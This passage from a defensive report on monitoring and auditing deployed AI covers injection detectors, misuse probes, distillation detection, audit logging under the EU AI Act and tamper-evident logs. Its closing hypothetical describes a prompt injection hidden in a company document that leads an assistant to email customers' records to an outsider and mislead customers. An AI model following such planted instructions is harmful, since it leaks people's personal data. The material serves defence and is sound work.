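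Kramár and colleagues compared this second probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge. The judge wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary short prompts, against 0.7 per cent for the probe, but 14 per cent of harmless questions about computer security, against 7 per cent for the probe. Using the probe for clear cases and the judge for the most uncertain 8 per cent gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had reported a similar gain from combining a probe with a judge, and suggests spending the savings on a larger model or human review as the second step.

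Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini. The hospital can't see its provider's activations, but it could run a classifier or a judge at its own gateway.

Other tools translate a model's internal activity into text, so that a monitor can look for problems nobody trained a probe to find. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in December 2026 that such tools are the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team considers this work more urgent than before because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that has only their text may miss more (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

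Attackers who adapt have defeated many published detectors, so detection rates measured on fixed sets of attacks are best treated as upper limits.

### Prompt injections in tool outputs

A prompt injection often reaches a model in tool output, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. An operator can screen each tool output before the model receives it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors and two judges on this task.

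Liu replayed recorded tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and team chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. The first replay involved no language model and no attacker, so every output was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted instructions in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled every changed output an injection. A third set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

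The table gives false alarms at each detector's default threshold. The detection columns use a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs in the same set.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
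| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | Not reported | Not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | Not reported | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

False alarms accumulate within a task because one flagged tool output is enough to stop it, and AgentDojo's tasks produce about 3.5 outputs each. If a detector flags 30 per cent of outputs independently, it should stop about 1 − 0.7^3.5, or 71 per cent, of tasks, which is close to the 69.1 per cent that Liu measured for ProtectAI v2. Some of the errors are obvious, such as when PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message that contained only a notice that a password had been updated.

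PIGuard did very well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. Training on these prompts did not help PIGuard, which caught 52.1 per cent of the τ-bench outputs with instructions from its training data and 55.8 per cent of those with new ones. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training data. Horizon-Labs fits this explanation, since its developers trained it on tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attacks in the training sources checked.

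The judges did worse than the best small detectors, but Liu tested two small models from 2024 with a single wording of the instructions. A current model would probably do better but cost more per tool output.

A detector's published score is therefore a poor guide for the hospital. Its ranking for detection on one benchmark poorly predicted its ranking on another. False alarm rates were more consistent between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and the hospital can easily measure them by running a few hundred harmless queries on its own booking system and counting the alarms. It may also be able to lower them with little effort. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent, and it still caught about as many injections.

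### Ten thousand false alarms for 95 attacks

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95 per cent of hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

True alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9 per cent

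Staff would read about 106 alarms for every attack they found. At two minutes per alarm, this would take 336 hours a day, or the work of 42 people. Detecting every attack would add only five true alarms a day, while halving the false alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks when they chose thresholds. At the 1 per cent false alarm rate that Liu used to compare detectors, the provider would have 100,000 false alarms a day.

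A second stage of review can make the workload manageable. Suppose a slower, more accurate model checks every alarm and confirms 90 per cent of the real attacks, but also wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false alarms.

| Review | Attacks found | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real | Staff time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
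| Second stage wrongly confirms 1% | 86 | 100 | 46% | 6 hours |
| Second stage wrongly confirms 10% | 86 | 1,000 | 8% | 36 hours |

In exchange, the system misses nine more attacks. The last row is included because 1 per cent may be too optimistic. The second stage sees only requests that the first has already flagged, and if one model wrongly flags a harmless request, another may well do the same. It helps if the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less on jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier gave the best results.

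A two-stage system was tried on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The probe could flag so many requests because each one only went on to a second check. On 10 million requests, these rates would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the 10 million were hostile, at least 98 per cent of the refusals would be mistakes.

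A small deployer has an easier task. If the hospital's chatbot receives 1,000 requests a week, a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces one false alarm a week, which a member of staff can read.

The provider can also count alarms by account. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and the 100 hostile requests come from five of these accounts, 20 from each. A harmless account gets 0.1 false alarms a day on average, and only about 1 in 6,500 gets three or more. If the provider investigates every account with at least three alarms, it will investigate about 15 harmless accounts and almost certainly all five hostile ones. This result is too optimistic because it assumes false alarms are random, whereas a teacher of computer security might set off the detector every day. But it shows how much a provider gains by looking at requests together.

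### Early detectors of repeated queries

Anyone who can query a model can train another model on its answers. Engineers call this model extraction, or distillation when the copy learns to imitate the original's outputs. Companies also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the technique itself is legitimate.

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, was an early method for detecting attempts to copy a model, designed for models such as image classifiers. For each new query from a customer, it finds the most similar earlier query that received the same label and records the distance between them. An ordinary customer's distances tend to follow a bell curve. The copying programs of the time generated many queries by altering earlier ones in regular steps, so their distances bunched together. PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for whether data fit a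 bell curve, and raises an alarm when the fit is poor.

According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), methods like PRADA suit settings where each account is either wholly legitimate or contains a complete attack, and they don't transfer directly to text. The paper's detector compares all traffic in a period with harmless traffic from earlier periods, so it doesn't depend on finding an attacker's account.

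Blacklight, from 2022, detects evasion rather than copying. An attacker who cannot see inside an image model may send it thousands of nearly identical versions of a picture to find one that it misclassifies. Ordinary hashes can't match these versions because no two are exactly the same. Blacklight rounds the pixel values, then hashes many short, overlapping stretches of the image and keeps a small selection of the hashes. Nearly identical images share many of these hashes, while unrelated images share almost none. The system compares each new image with those from all accounts, so opening a second account doesn't help the attacker avoid detection. It stores only the hashes, not the images.

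### Mass copying through many accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to copy it. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without attracting attention.

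Anthropic connected the accounts through overlapping internet addresses and request metadata. In the DeepSeek traffic, accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Some prompts were harmless individually but suspicious in bulk. For example, variations of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

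These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and the company does not report how many legitimate accounts it suspected by mistake. However, Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, cites similar activity described by others: a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts reported by Google, and a US government advisory on industrial-scale copying.

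Khilar asks what a provider could still detect if addresses and payments provided no clues. The proposed monitor summarises the topics of each account's queries and compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal in the same way, and raises an alarm if the group stands out more than the most distinctive groups from past weeks.

In a test on 17 weeks of real chat traffic, Khilar added 50 accounts that asked questions from datasets used to train models. The monitor detected them in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. Detectors that examined one account at a time had caught almost nothing in earlier weeks of the same kind of traffic. When one version of the monitor raised an alarm in those earlier weeks, at least 94 per cent of the accounts it flagged were attacking accounts, but it flagged only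 12 to 31 per cent of all the attacking accounts.

The test was much easier than the problem a large provider faces. The 50 accounts made up between 14 and 50 per cent of all the accounts observed, but among 100,000 accounts they would make up only 0.05 per cent. When the share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive without raising too many false alarms.

Harmless groups can also look like copying. When Khilar simulated three or ten accounts running a standard set of maths questions, as a company might before choosing a model, the alarm sounded in about 80 per cent of weeks. A better algorithm can't entirely remove this problem. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like a copying campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. Any test that reacts to the campaign reacts equally to its harmless double,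 so

share of campaigns caught ≤ α ÷ π

If harmless activity produces queries that look the same as an attack campaign's in 10 per cent of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, it can catch at most 10 per cent of such campaigns from their queries alone.

Other evidence gets around this limit. Khilar tested a monitor on the assumption that the provider had identified 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, as it might through a shared payment card. Starting from those, the monitor found 96 to 100 per cent of the campaign's accounts. A live system would do worse, because the experiment used thresholds chosen in hindsight and a known number of accounts, but the result suggests that content and metadata are much more useful together than apart.

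### Stolen keys and divided tasks

A request made with a stolen password or key may be identical to one from its owner. The operator therefore has to compare the account's current use with its past use and look for changes, such as a new network, activity at 3 a.m., ten times the usual volume, or programming questions from an account that had only ever translated letters. A key shared by many people shows overlapping sessions and several unrelated sets of habits. Resellers can produce this pattern on a large scale. Anthropic describes a proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers.

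All of these signs can have innocent explanations, such as a business trip or a new product. The hospital's account would look shared to its provider, because every patient's question arrives under the hospital's key. If one patient abused the chatbot, the provider could see only that something was wrong with the hospital's traffic. The hospital could attach a substitute identifier to each patient's questions, so that the provider could tell patients apart without learning their names.

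A harmful task can also consist of harmless parts. Listing the computers on a network, writing a login script and compressing a folder are all routine work for an administrator, but together they could be steps in a theft. If the steps occur in one conversation, a detector can examine the whole conversation each time, as Claude does when it assesses itself.

Kramár and colleagues tested detectors on artificial conversations that began innocently and became openly malicious over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 14 per cent of them, and the probe they selected missed 26 per cent. On similar conversations that stayed harmless, the judge raised false alarms 20 per cent of the time and the probe 11 per cent. These error rates are high compared with those on ordinary prompts. The test covered only single conversations in which the malicious intention eventually became explicit.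 A person who divides a task among several conversations or accounts may never state their intention.

### What a detector has to remember

A detector that keeps no record of a request once the model has answered can't recognise any of these patterns, because they appear only when requests are compared. What the detector needs to store varies, and often it doesn't need the text of the requests.

| Pattern | What the system has to keep |
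|---|---|
| Repeated alarms from one account | A count of alarms for each account |
| Nearly identical images | A small set of hashes for each image |
| Copying through one account | Earlier queries, or summaries that allow distances to be measured |
| Copying through many accounts | Topic summaries for each account and statistics on past traffic |
| Stolen or shared key | The account's usual networks, hours, volume and kinds of task |
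| Task divided among conversations | A summary or risk score for each earlier conversation |

Weak evidence needs a longer memory. Khilar applies a standard result for a campaign that continues from week to week:

average weeks to detection ≈ ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ D

Here α is the permitted false alarm rate, and D measures how far the scores in a week with the campaign differ from those in an ordinary week. With α at 1 per cent, ln(1 ÷ α) is about 4.6, so a campaign with a D of 0.5 takes about nine weeks to detect. A provider that deleted all its evidence every week would have to start again each time and might never detect the campaign. But it can carry the evidence forward as a single running total, like the imaginary winnings in a test based on e-values, so it could delete the prompts after updating the total.

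The text of requests becomes important again once the system raises an alert. A reviewer who has only a list of accounts and a score may be unable to tell a company testing a model from a competitor copying it, and could close the accounts of a paying customer. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the text of flagged requests longer than the rest, although how long anyone should keep prompts is disputed. This helps less with attacks spread over many weeks, because the system may not have flagged the early requests, and the operator will then have deleted their text before the pattern appears.

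## What must a log record to support an audit?

An auditor has to establish what happened in a particular case, perhaps months later, whereas a detector can often work from counts, hashes and scores. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on AI system logging from two international standards bodies, defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence and judging it against set criteria. The auditor can be one of the hospital's own staff, a customer or a regulator.

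If a patient complains that the hospital's chatbot booked the wrong scan, the auditor will want to know who asked for the booking and in what words, which model and system prompt handled it, what the model read and did, whether a safeguard was triggered, and who has looked at the record since.

### Fields that answer an auditor's questions

The log entry should include the patient's account, the session and the permission under which the chatbot acted, because the booking system may record the caller only as "chatbot".

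The hospital should log both the model name it requested and the version that the provider reports, because providers sometimes redirect a name to a different model, as Together AI did in January 2026. ETSI recommends that developers help operators cope with model changes, for example by letting them request a specific version.

The log needs only a version number and a hash for the system prompt if the hospital keeps the text of every version. The application should compute the hash from the text it actually sends. If it copied the hash from a release record, an intruder could edit the prompt on the server and the log would still show the approved version.

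The same applies to documents. Staff may later rewrite a leaflet under the same file name, so the entry needs a version or hash as well as the name. It should also give the document's source, because a letter uploaded by a patient deserves less trust than a leaflet written by the hospital.

The log has to record the actions a model requested separately from those that took effect. For example, the application may block a booking the model requested, or it may retry after the booking system fails and possibly make two appointments. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, the ISO/IEC draft requires logs to capture retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person.

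Each safeguard check needs a log entry, even when the request is allowed through. If a filter logs only what it blocks, an auditor can't tell whether an unlogged request was cleared or never checked. Recording the score and threshold also helps the auditor identify near misses, such as a request that scored 0.79 against a threshold of 0.80.

### A sample entry

In this invented example, a patient uploads a referral letter and asks the chatbot to book the scan it mentions. The hashes are shortened.

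| Question | Field | Sample value | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Account | patient-5d81 | Metadata |
| | Session and permission | 9c40; may book own appointments | Metadata |
| What did they ask, and when? | Times of request and answer | 2026-12-02, 09:14:07 and 09:14:12 UTC | Metadata |
| | Patient's message | "Please book the scan in this letter." | Content |
| What answered? | Model requested | clinic-large | Metadata |
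| | Model version reported | clinic-large-2026-10-14 | Metadata |
| | System prompt | Version 41, hash b7e0… | Metadata |
| | Settings | Temperature 0.2, limit of 800 tokens | Metadata |
| | Inference requests | 2 | Metadata |
| What did the model read? | Document | Patient upload 20931, hash 41cc… | Metadata |
| | Text of the document | "Please arrange a CT scan of the chest." | Content |
| What did it do? | Tool called | create_booking, one attempt | Metadata |
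| | Tool arguments | CT scan, abdomen, 14 December, 10:20 | Content |
| | Tool status | Succeeded, booking 77120 | Metadata |
| | Tool result | "Booked: CT scan, abdomen." | Content |
| | Answer | "Your CT scan is booked for Monday 14 December at 10:20." | Content |
| Which safeguard acted? | Injection detector | Version 7, score 0.03, threshold 0.80, allowed | Metadata |
| | Permission check | Own appointments only, allowed | Metadata |
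| | Human approval | Not required | Metadata |
| How does this fit with other records? | Trace identifier | 7f3a…, also sent to the booking system | Metadata |
| | Entry number and previous hash | 48213, e90d… | Metadata |

The letter specified a chest scan, but the model sent "abdomen" to the booking tool, which booked an abdominal scan. The model's answer left out the body part, so the patient had no chance to notice the error. The auditor can find it only from the five content fields, because the metadata show an approved request, a harmless document and a successful booking.

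The metadata aren't anonymous either. Anyone who can open booking 77120 can find out which patient is having a scan.

### Recording who views the log

The hospital needs a separate access log, because adding later readers to the entry would change a record that is supposed to stay fixed. Each time someone opens entry 48213, the access log should record who did so, when, for what stated reason, which fields they saw and whether they exported a copy. It should also record searches, because a member of staff who searches the entries for a neighbour's name learns something even if the search finds nothing.

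VDE reports that under the ISO/IEC draft, an organisation's own rules, called a governance scheme, determine who can read, write or delete logs. Outside parties may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The person who administers the main log should preferably not control the access log, or they could read patients' conversations and delete the record of having done so. The access log doesn't need to include the conversations, so the hospital can let more people check it.

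### Traces of an agent's work

Engineers usually record an agent's work as a trace, a set of linked entries with a shared identifier. Each entry, called a span, covers one operation and identifies the span that started it. In the booking example, one span would cover the whole task, and the spans beneath it would cover reading the letter, the first model call, making the booking and the second model call. The sample entry combines these spans in one record.

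The order of spans can rule out possible causes. If the agent sent an email before it opened a web page containing a prompt injection, the page can't have caused the email. Clocks on different servers may differ by more than the gap between two steps, so the links between spans are often better evidence of order than the timestamps. The ISO/IEC draft requires providers that use timestamps to explain and justify the timestamps' accuracy.

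A trace should also show what each inference request contained. During a long task, an agent may summarise or drop older text to make room, so a warning that it read an hour ago may have been missing from the prompt when it acted. But agents usually resend the earlier text with every request, which makes full copies wasteful. If a task has 50 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens, the prompts contain

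1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens

although only 50,000 of them are new. The operator can store each piece of text once and have each span list the hashes of the pieces in its prompt, in order.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI. These standardize the names of fields such as the model requested, the model that answered, token counts and the tool called, so that an auditor can read traces from different products in the same way. By default, software that follows the conventions should not capture prompts, outputs or system instructions. Operators can turn on capture, or store the text elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. In 2025 the project still labelled the conventions as in development, so field names could change, and a long-lived log should record which version it used.

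Engineers designed tracing mainly to find slow or broken software, and two common tracing practices are unsuitable for audits. Many operators keep only a sample of traces to save money. A hospital that kept 1 per cent would have a 1 per cent chance of holding the trace of the wrong booking. Tracing software may also discard spans when its queue is full. This is most likely during a burst of traffic, which an attack can cause. The ISO/IEC draft requires technical documentation to specify how a system handles failures such as a full log memory. For an agent that can send money or change medical records, the safest design is probably to refuse any action that the system can't log first.

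### Why a stored prompt may not reproduce the answer

An auditor who sends the prompt again may get a different answer from the one in the log, because servers choose tokens partly at random, and rounding varies with the load even at temperature zero. The provider may also have retired the model or changed a filter that the hospital can't see. The booking tool would return a different result too, because the 10:20 appointment is no longer free, and the model would respond to that result.

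The log must hold the original output and tool results, or at least their hashes if someone else keeps the text. During a rerun, the auditor should replay the recorded tool results rather than call the tools again, which would book another scan.

Repeated runs can show how often a model makes a mistake. If it chooses "abdomen" in 30 of 100 runs, the hospital has a common fault to fix. If it never does, the mistake may still be genuine, because a mistake that occurs 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of not appearing in 100 runs.

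A provider that has logged the seed can also recompute the recorded answer, as in Token-DiFR, to check whether the stated model version could plausibly have produced it. This check wouldn't explain why the model confused a chest with an abdomen.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that only books appointments is probably not high-risk, but one that decides which patients need urgent care may be.

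The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The system must record events relevant to identifying when it may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could use these records to investigate a wrongful arrest. But the list doesn't include the version of the system, how similar two faces had to be to count as a match, or the input data from searches that found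 no match. The required fields alone therefore can't show how often the system missed someone.

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, to the extent that they control them. Article 19 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) sets out the provider's duty, and Article 26(6) (on the European Commission's *Article 26* page) sets out the deployer's. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A hospital that builds its own triage chatbot and puts it into service under its own name may count as its provider, even if another company supplies the model.

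None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page shows the same requirements as before, with the new dates. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after it. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could include a public hospital's triage system, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

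The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order operators it supervises to keep data that the office needs to assess compliance. The office generally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. An operator that deletes its logs after six months could therefore lack the records to answer a later accusation.

### Unfinished standards

Providers were supposed to get the technical detail from standards, but the standards were delayed. The amendment's preamble gives this delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

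According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, and its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. Smith says the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, refers to a 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 24970 but lists only the 2025 draft. The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 is planned for publication on 14 June 2027, and the companion on 30 May 2027. Even if both appear on time, providers will have only about six months before the first duties apply.

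The ISO/IEC draft lists the usual parts of a log entry as a timestamp, the source, the type of event, the data and a severity level. It groups the triggers for an entry into ordinary operation (such as errors, unusual inputs and user requests), automated monitoring (such as detected attacks and drift) and human oversight. The provider chooses which events to log according to risk and may change how often it logs them, for example by logging more frequently during a cyberattack.

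The European companion, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, explains what Article 12 means by traceability. The logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Where harm could be irreversible, the provider has to plan for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That could take years if a triage system overlooks early signs of cancer.

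### Do the rules say enough about which events matter?

Critics can object that these rules require operators to log relevant events but let them decide which events are relevant. One hospital could log every tool call and another only software errors, and both could argue that they had followed Article 12, but an auditor could not compare their logs. The organisation under audit would also have chosen the evidence, and it may have overlooked the same risk in its logging as in its design.

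The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft states that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and that relevance can change with users' needs or through interactions with other AI systems. A fixed list of what to log could therefore quickly become outdated. For example, a list written for fraud detectors would have required a prediction and a score, but left out the documents an agent reads and the tools it calls. A list long enough to cover everything would force small operators to collect personal data they might never need.

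The drafts try to make the provider's choice of what to log open to challenge. The ISO/IEC draft requires providers to explain and justify their criteria for which events are relevant and which they log, and CEN's draft has a section on continually reassessing the choice. An auditor can therefore examine the reasons as well as the log. This helps when the auditor knows the system well, but any events the provider chose not to record are still missing from the log.

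The objection is strongest for metadata that nearly every audit needs. The appliedAI Institute links a log of inference events to all three purposes in Article 12, because the log can help to find inputs that caused unwanted behaviour, detect drift and monitor operation. A short compulsory list could cover the model version, system prompt version, documents read, tools called and safeguards applied, while the decision to log content would depend on the risk. Legislators have already written such a list for biometric identification. A log with the proposed fields would not have explained the wrong scan, but the auditor could have used it to identify which document and tool call to examine.

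### Making alterations detectable

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log. An intruder may want to remove their own entries, and a hospital facing a lawsuit may want to change the record of a bad answer. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

The simplest design is a hash chain. The system combines each new entry, eᵢ, with the previous hash, hᵢ₋₁, and hashes the result:

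hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash is computed from that entry joined with the previous hash. If someone edits entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. An auditor who kept the original last hash can recompute the chain and see that the new last hash doesn't match.

The chain is little use if the hospital holds the only copy. An intruder who controls the log can edit entry 500 and recompute the following hashes in less than a second. They can also delete the last ten of 1,000 entries, because the first 990 still form a valid chain. The hospital should regularly send its latest hash and the number of entries to another party, such as an auditor or its provider. If it does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite undetected only the entries added since the last message. The other party doesn't need access to patients' conversations,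 and the hash reveals nothing useful about patients.

Checking one entry in a long chain is slow because the auditor may have to process every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the system hashes each one (giving a, b, c and d), then hashes a with b and c with d. It hashes those two results together to get a single value called the root.

To prove that the log contains the third entry, the hospital gives the auditor that entry, the hash d and the combined hash of a and b. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines it with d, and combines the result with the hash of a and b. If this produces the root that the auditor received earlier, the entry was in the log and hasn't changed.

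Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so about 20 hashes can prove that an entry is in a log of a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. The auditor can check the wrong booking without seeing any other patient's entry. A similar proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Public logs of the certificates that identify websites use Merkle trees in this way.

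The hospital can delete old conversations and still keep the log tamper-evident if it stores the text separately and puts only the text's hash in the chain. The system should add a random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise someone could work out the deleted text by hashing every likely combination of scan and date until one matched.

A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show each auditor a different one. Both would pass every check. The auditors would discover this only by comparing the roots they had received, ideally through a public record.

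### Events that nobody recorded

Hashes protect an entry only after a program has written it. An intruder who takes over the application can make it record "chest" while sending "abdomen" to the booking system, and the false entry will fit into the chain. The intruder can also stop the application from writing an entry, which leaves no gap in the chain because the next entry follows the last one recorded.

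An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing records from separate systems. If the gateway counted 10,412 requests in a day and the application logged 10,398, the difference of 14 needs an explanation. The provider's bill gives another count, in tokens. A booking made with the chatbot's credentials but without a matching trace is even more suspicious. These comparisons work best when different people control the systems, because an intruder then has to alter all the records consistently.

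CEN's draft definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. A log can therefore include regular entries confirming that each component that writes to it is working. If the injection detector normally writes an entry every minute and stops for an hour, an auditor can tell that something is wrong, but not what the detector missed. Comparing logs also cannot reveal an action that bypassed every system that keeps one. For example, if an intruder stole a model and ran it on their own computer, neither the hospital nor the provider would have a record of the prompts the intruder sent it.

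## How do logs help an organisation recover from a breach?

After a breach, an organisation has to stop the damage, find out who was harmed and repair the system, often with a legal deadline only days away. The example in this section is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented. An electricity supplier in the EU uses an assistant, built on a provider's language model, to answer questions from its 200,000 customers. The assistant can search the company's documents, open and update the record of the customer it is talking to, and send emails.

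At 10:12 on Monday 2 November 2026, an outsider uses a solar panel installer's stolen password to replace a guide to solar tariffs in the company's document library. The new guide differs only in one paragraph of white text, a prompt injection that instructs the assistant to email the customer's full record to a "verification team" at the outsider's address, mark the customer's file as verified, and tell the customer that the team may call. For nine days, the assistant often follows these instructions when customers ask about solar panels, while still answering their questions correctly.

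At 09:40 on Wednesday 11 November, an alert shows that the assistant has sent hundreds of emails to an address that doesn't belong to any customer.

### Preserving the records

The engineer on duty switches off the email tool, which stops the leak without changing any evidence. If the engineer then deleted the guide and restarted the assistant, the company would lose the hidden paragraph and could only guess whether it contained other instructions, such as to change customers' bank details.

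The company copies the logs, the document library and its search index, the assistant's stored notes, the system prompt and the settings. It suspends automatic deletion and asks its model provider and email company to keep their records too. It hashes the copies and sends the hashes to its lawyers, so that it can later show that nobody has altered the copies.

The provider's help is easier to get if the company has arranged it in advance. NCSC and CISA ask providers to give customers high-quality audit logs for incident response at no extra charge. ETSI recommends that developers and system operators help users contain an incident, and that contracts set out how they will do so.

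The preserved copy contains 18,000 conversations with 15,000 customers, many of whom never asked about solar panels. It is a new store of personal data, so access to it needs to be limited to a few people, and it needs its own deletion date.

### Finding the first affected request

The company takes the outsider's address from the alert and searches the logged tool arguments for it. The search finds 415 emails, the first sent at 14:27 on 2 November. The company uses that email's trace identifier to find the conversation that produced it. The log of that conversation lists the documents the assistant read, including the solar guide, with their hashes. The library's log shows that this version of the guide came from the installer's account at 10:12.

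A search for the guide's hash shows that the assistant first read the altered version at 11:03, more than three hours before the first email. It sent no email in that conversation, but it may have done something else, so the investigation has to start there. Engineers also check the installer's other uploads, because an attacker may have tested the attack with a different document first.

The guide has had the same file name since 1 June. If the assistant's log recorded only file names, and the library kept no version history, the company could not tell when the assistant began reading the altered text. The assistant reads the guide in about 71 conversations a day, so engineers might have to examine all of those since 1 June, some 11,600, instead of 640.

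### Listing the people and data affected

The 415 emails concern 385 customers, since the assistant sent some records more than once. The company can read the emails to see which data the outsider has on each customer. The outsider has the name, address and electricity use of all 385, and the bank account numbers of 120. The outsider also knows that 31 of the customers live with someone who depends on medical equipment, so the company can phone those 31 first.

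The email company's records also show 415 messages. If they showed 430, somebody might have removed entries from the assistant's log, and the list of 385 would be too short.

With poorer records, the company might have to warn many more people:

| What the records show | Customers the company may have to treat as affected |
|---|---|
| Recipient, customer and text of each email | 385, with the data each one lost |
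| Recipient and customer, but no text | 385, each presumed to have lost a full record |
| Which documents the assistant read for whom, but no emails | About 610 |
| Who used the assistant, and when | 15,000 |
| Nothing reliable | 200,000 |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires a company to judge the risk a breach poses to people. It doesn't require a company with poor logs to notify everyone, but a company that can't rule out that a customer was affected has little basis for telling a regulator that the customer is safe. If it wrote to all 15,000 users of the assistant, about 97 per cent of the letters would go to people who had lost nothing. The 31 households with medical equipment would get the same vague warning as everyone else.

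Regulators have penalised missing logs in ordinary databases. In October 2020, the UK's Information Commissioner fined the hotel company Marriott £18.4 million over an intrusion that began in 2014 and went unnoticed until 2018. The Commissioner found that Marriott had failed to log actions such as the export of entire database tables. The fine also covered several other security failings, so it doesn't show how large a fine for missing logs alone would be.

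### Revoking credentials

The company closes the installer's account as soon as it identifies the account from the library's log, without waiting for the list of customers. The account's history shows logins from an unfamiliar network since 29 October, so the company also checks every document the account has opened or changed since then.

The assistant has its own keys to the customer database and the email system. The log records the key and server used for each tool call, and every call came from the assistant's own server, so the outsider apparently never had the keys. Replacing the keys would lock out an intruder who had stolen them, but it would not have stopped any of these emails, because the outsider got the assistant to misuse its legitimate access.

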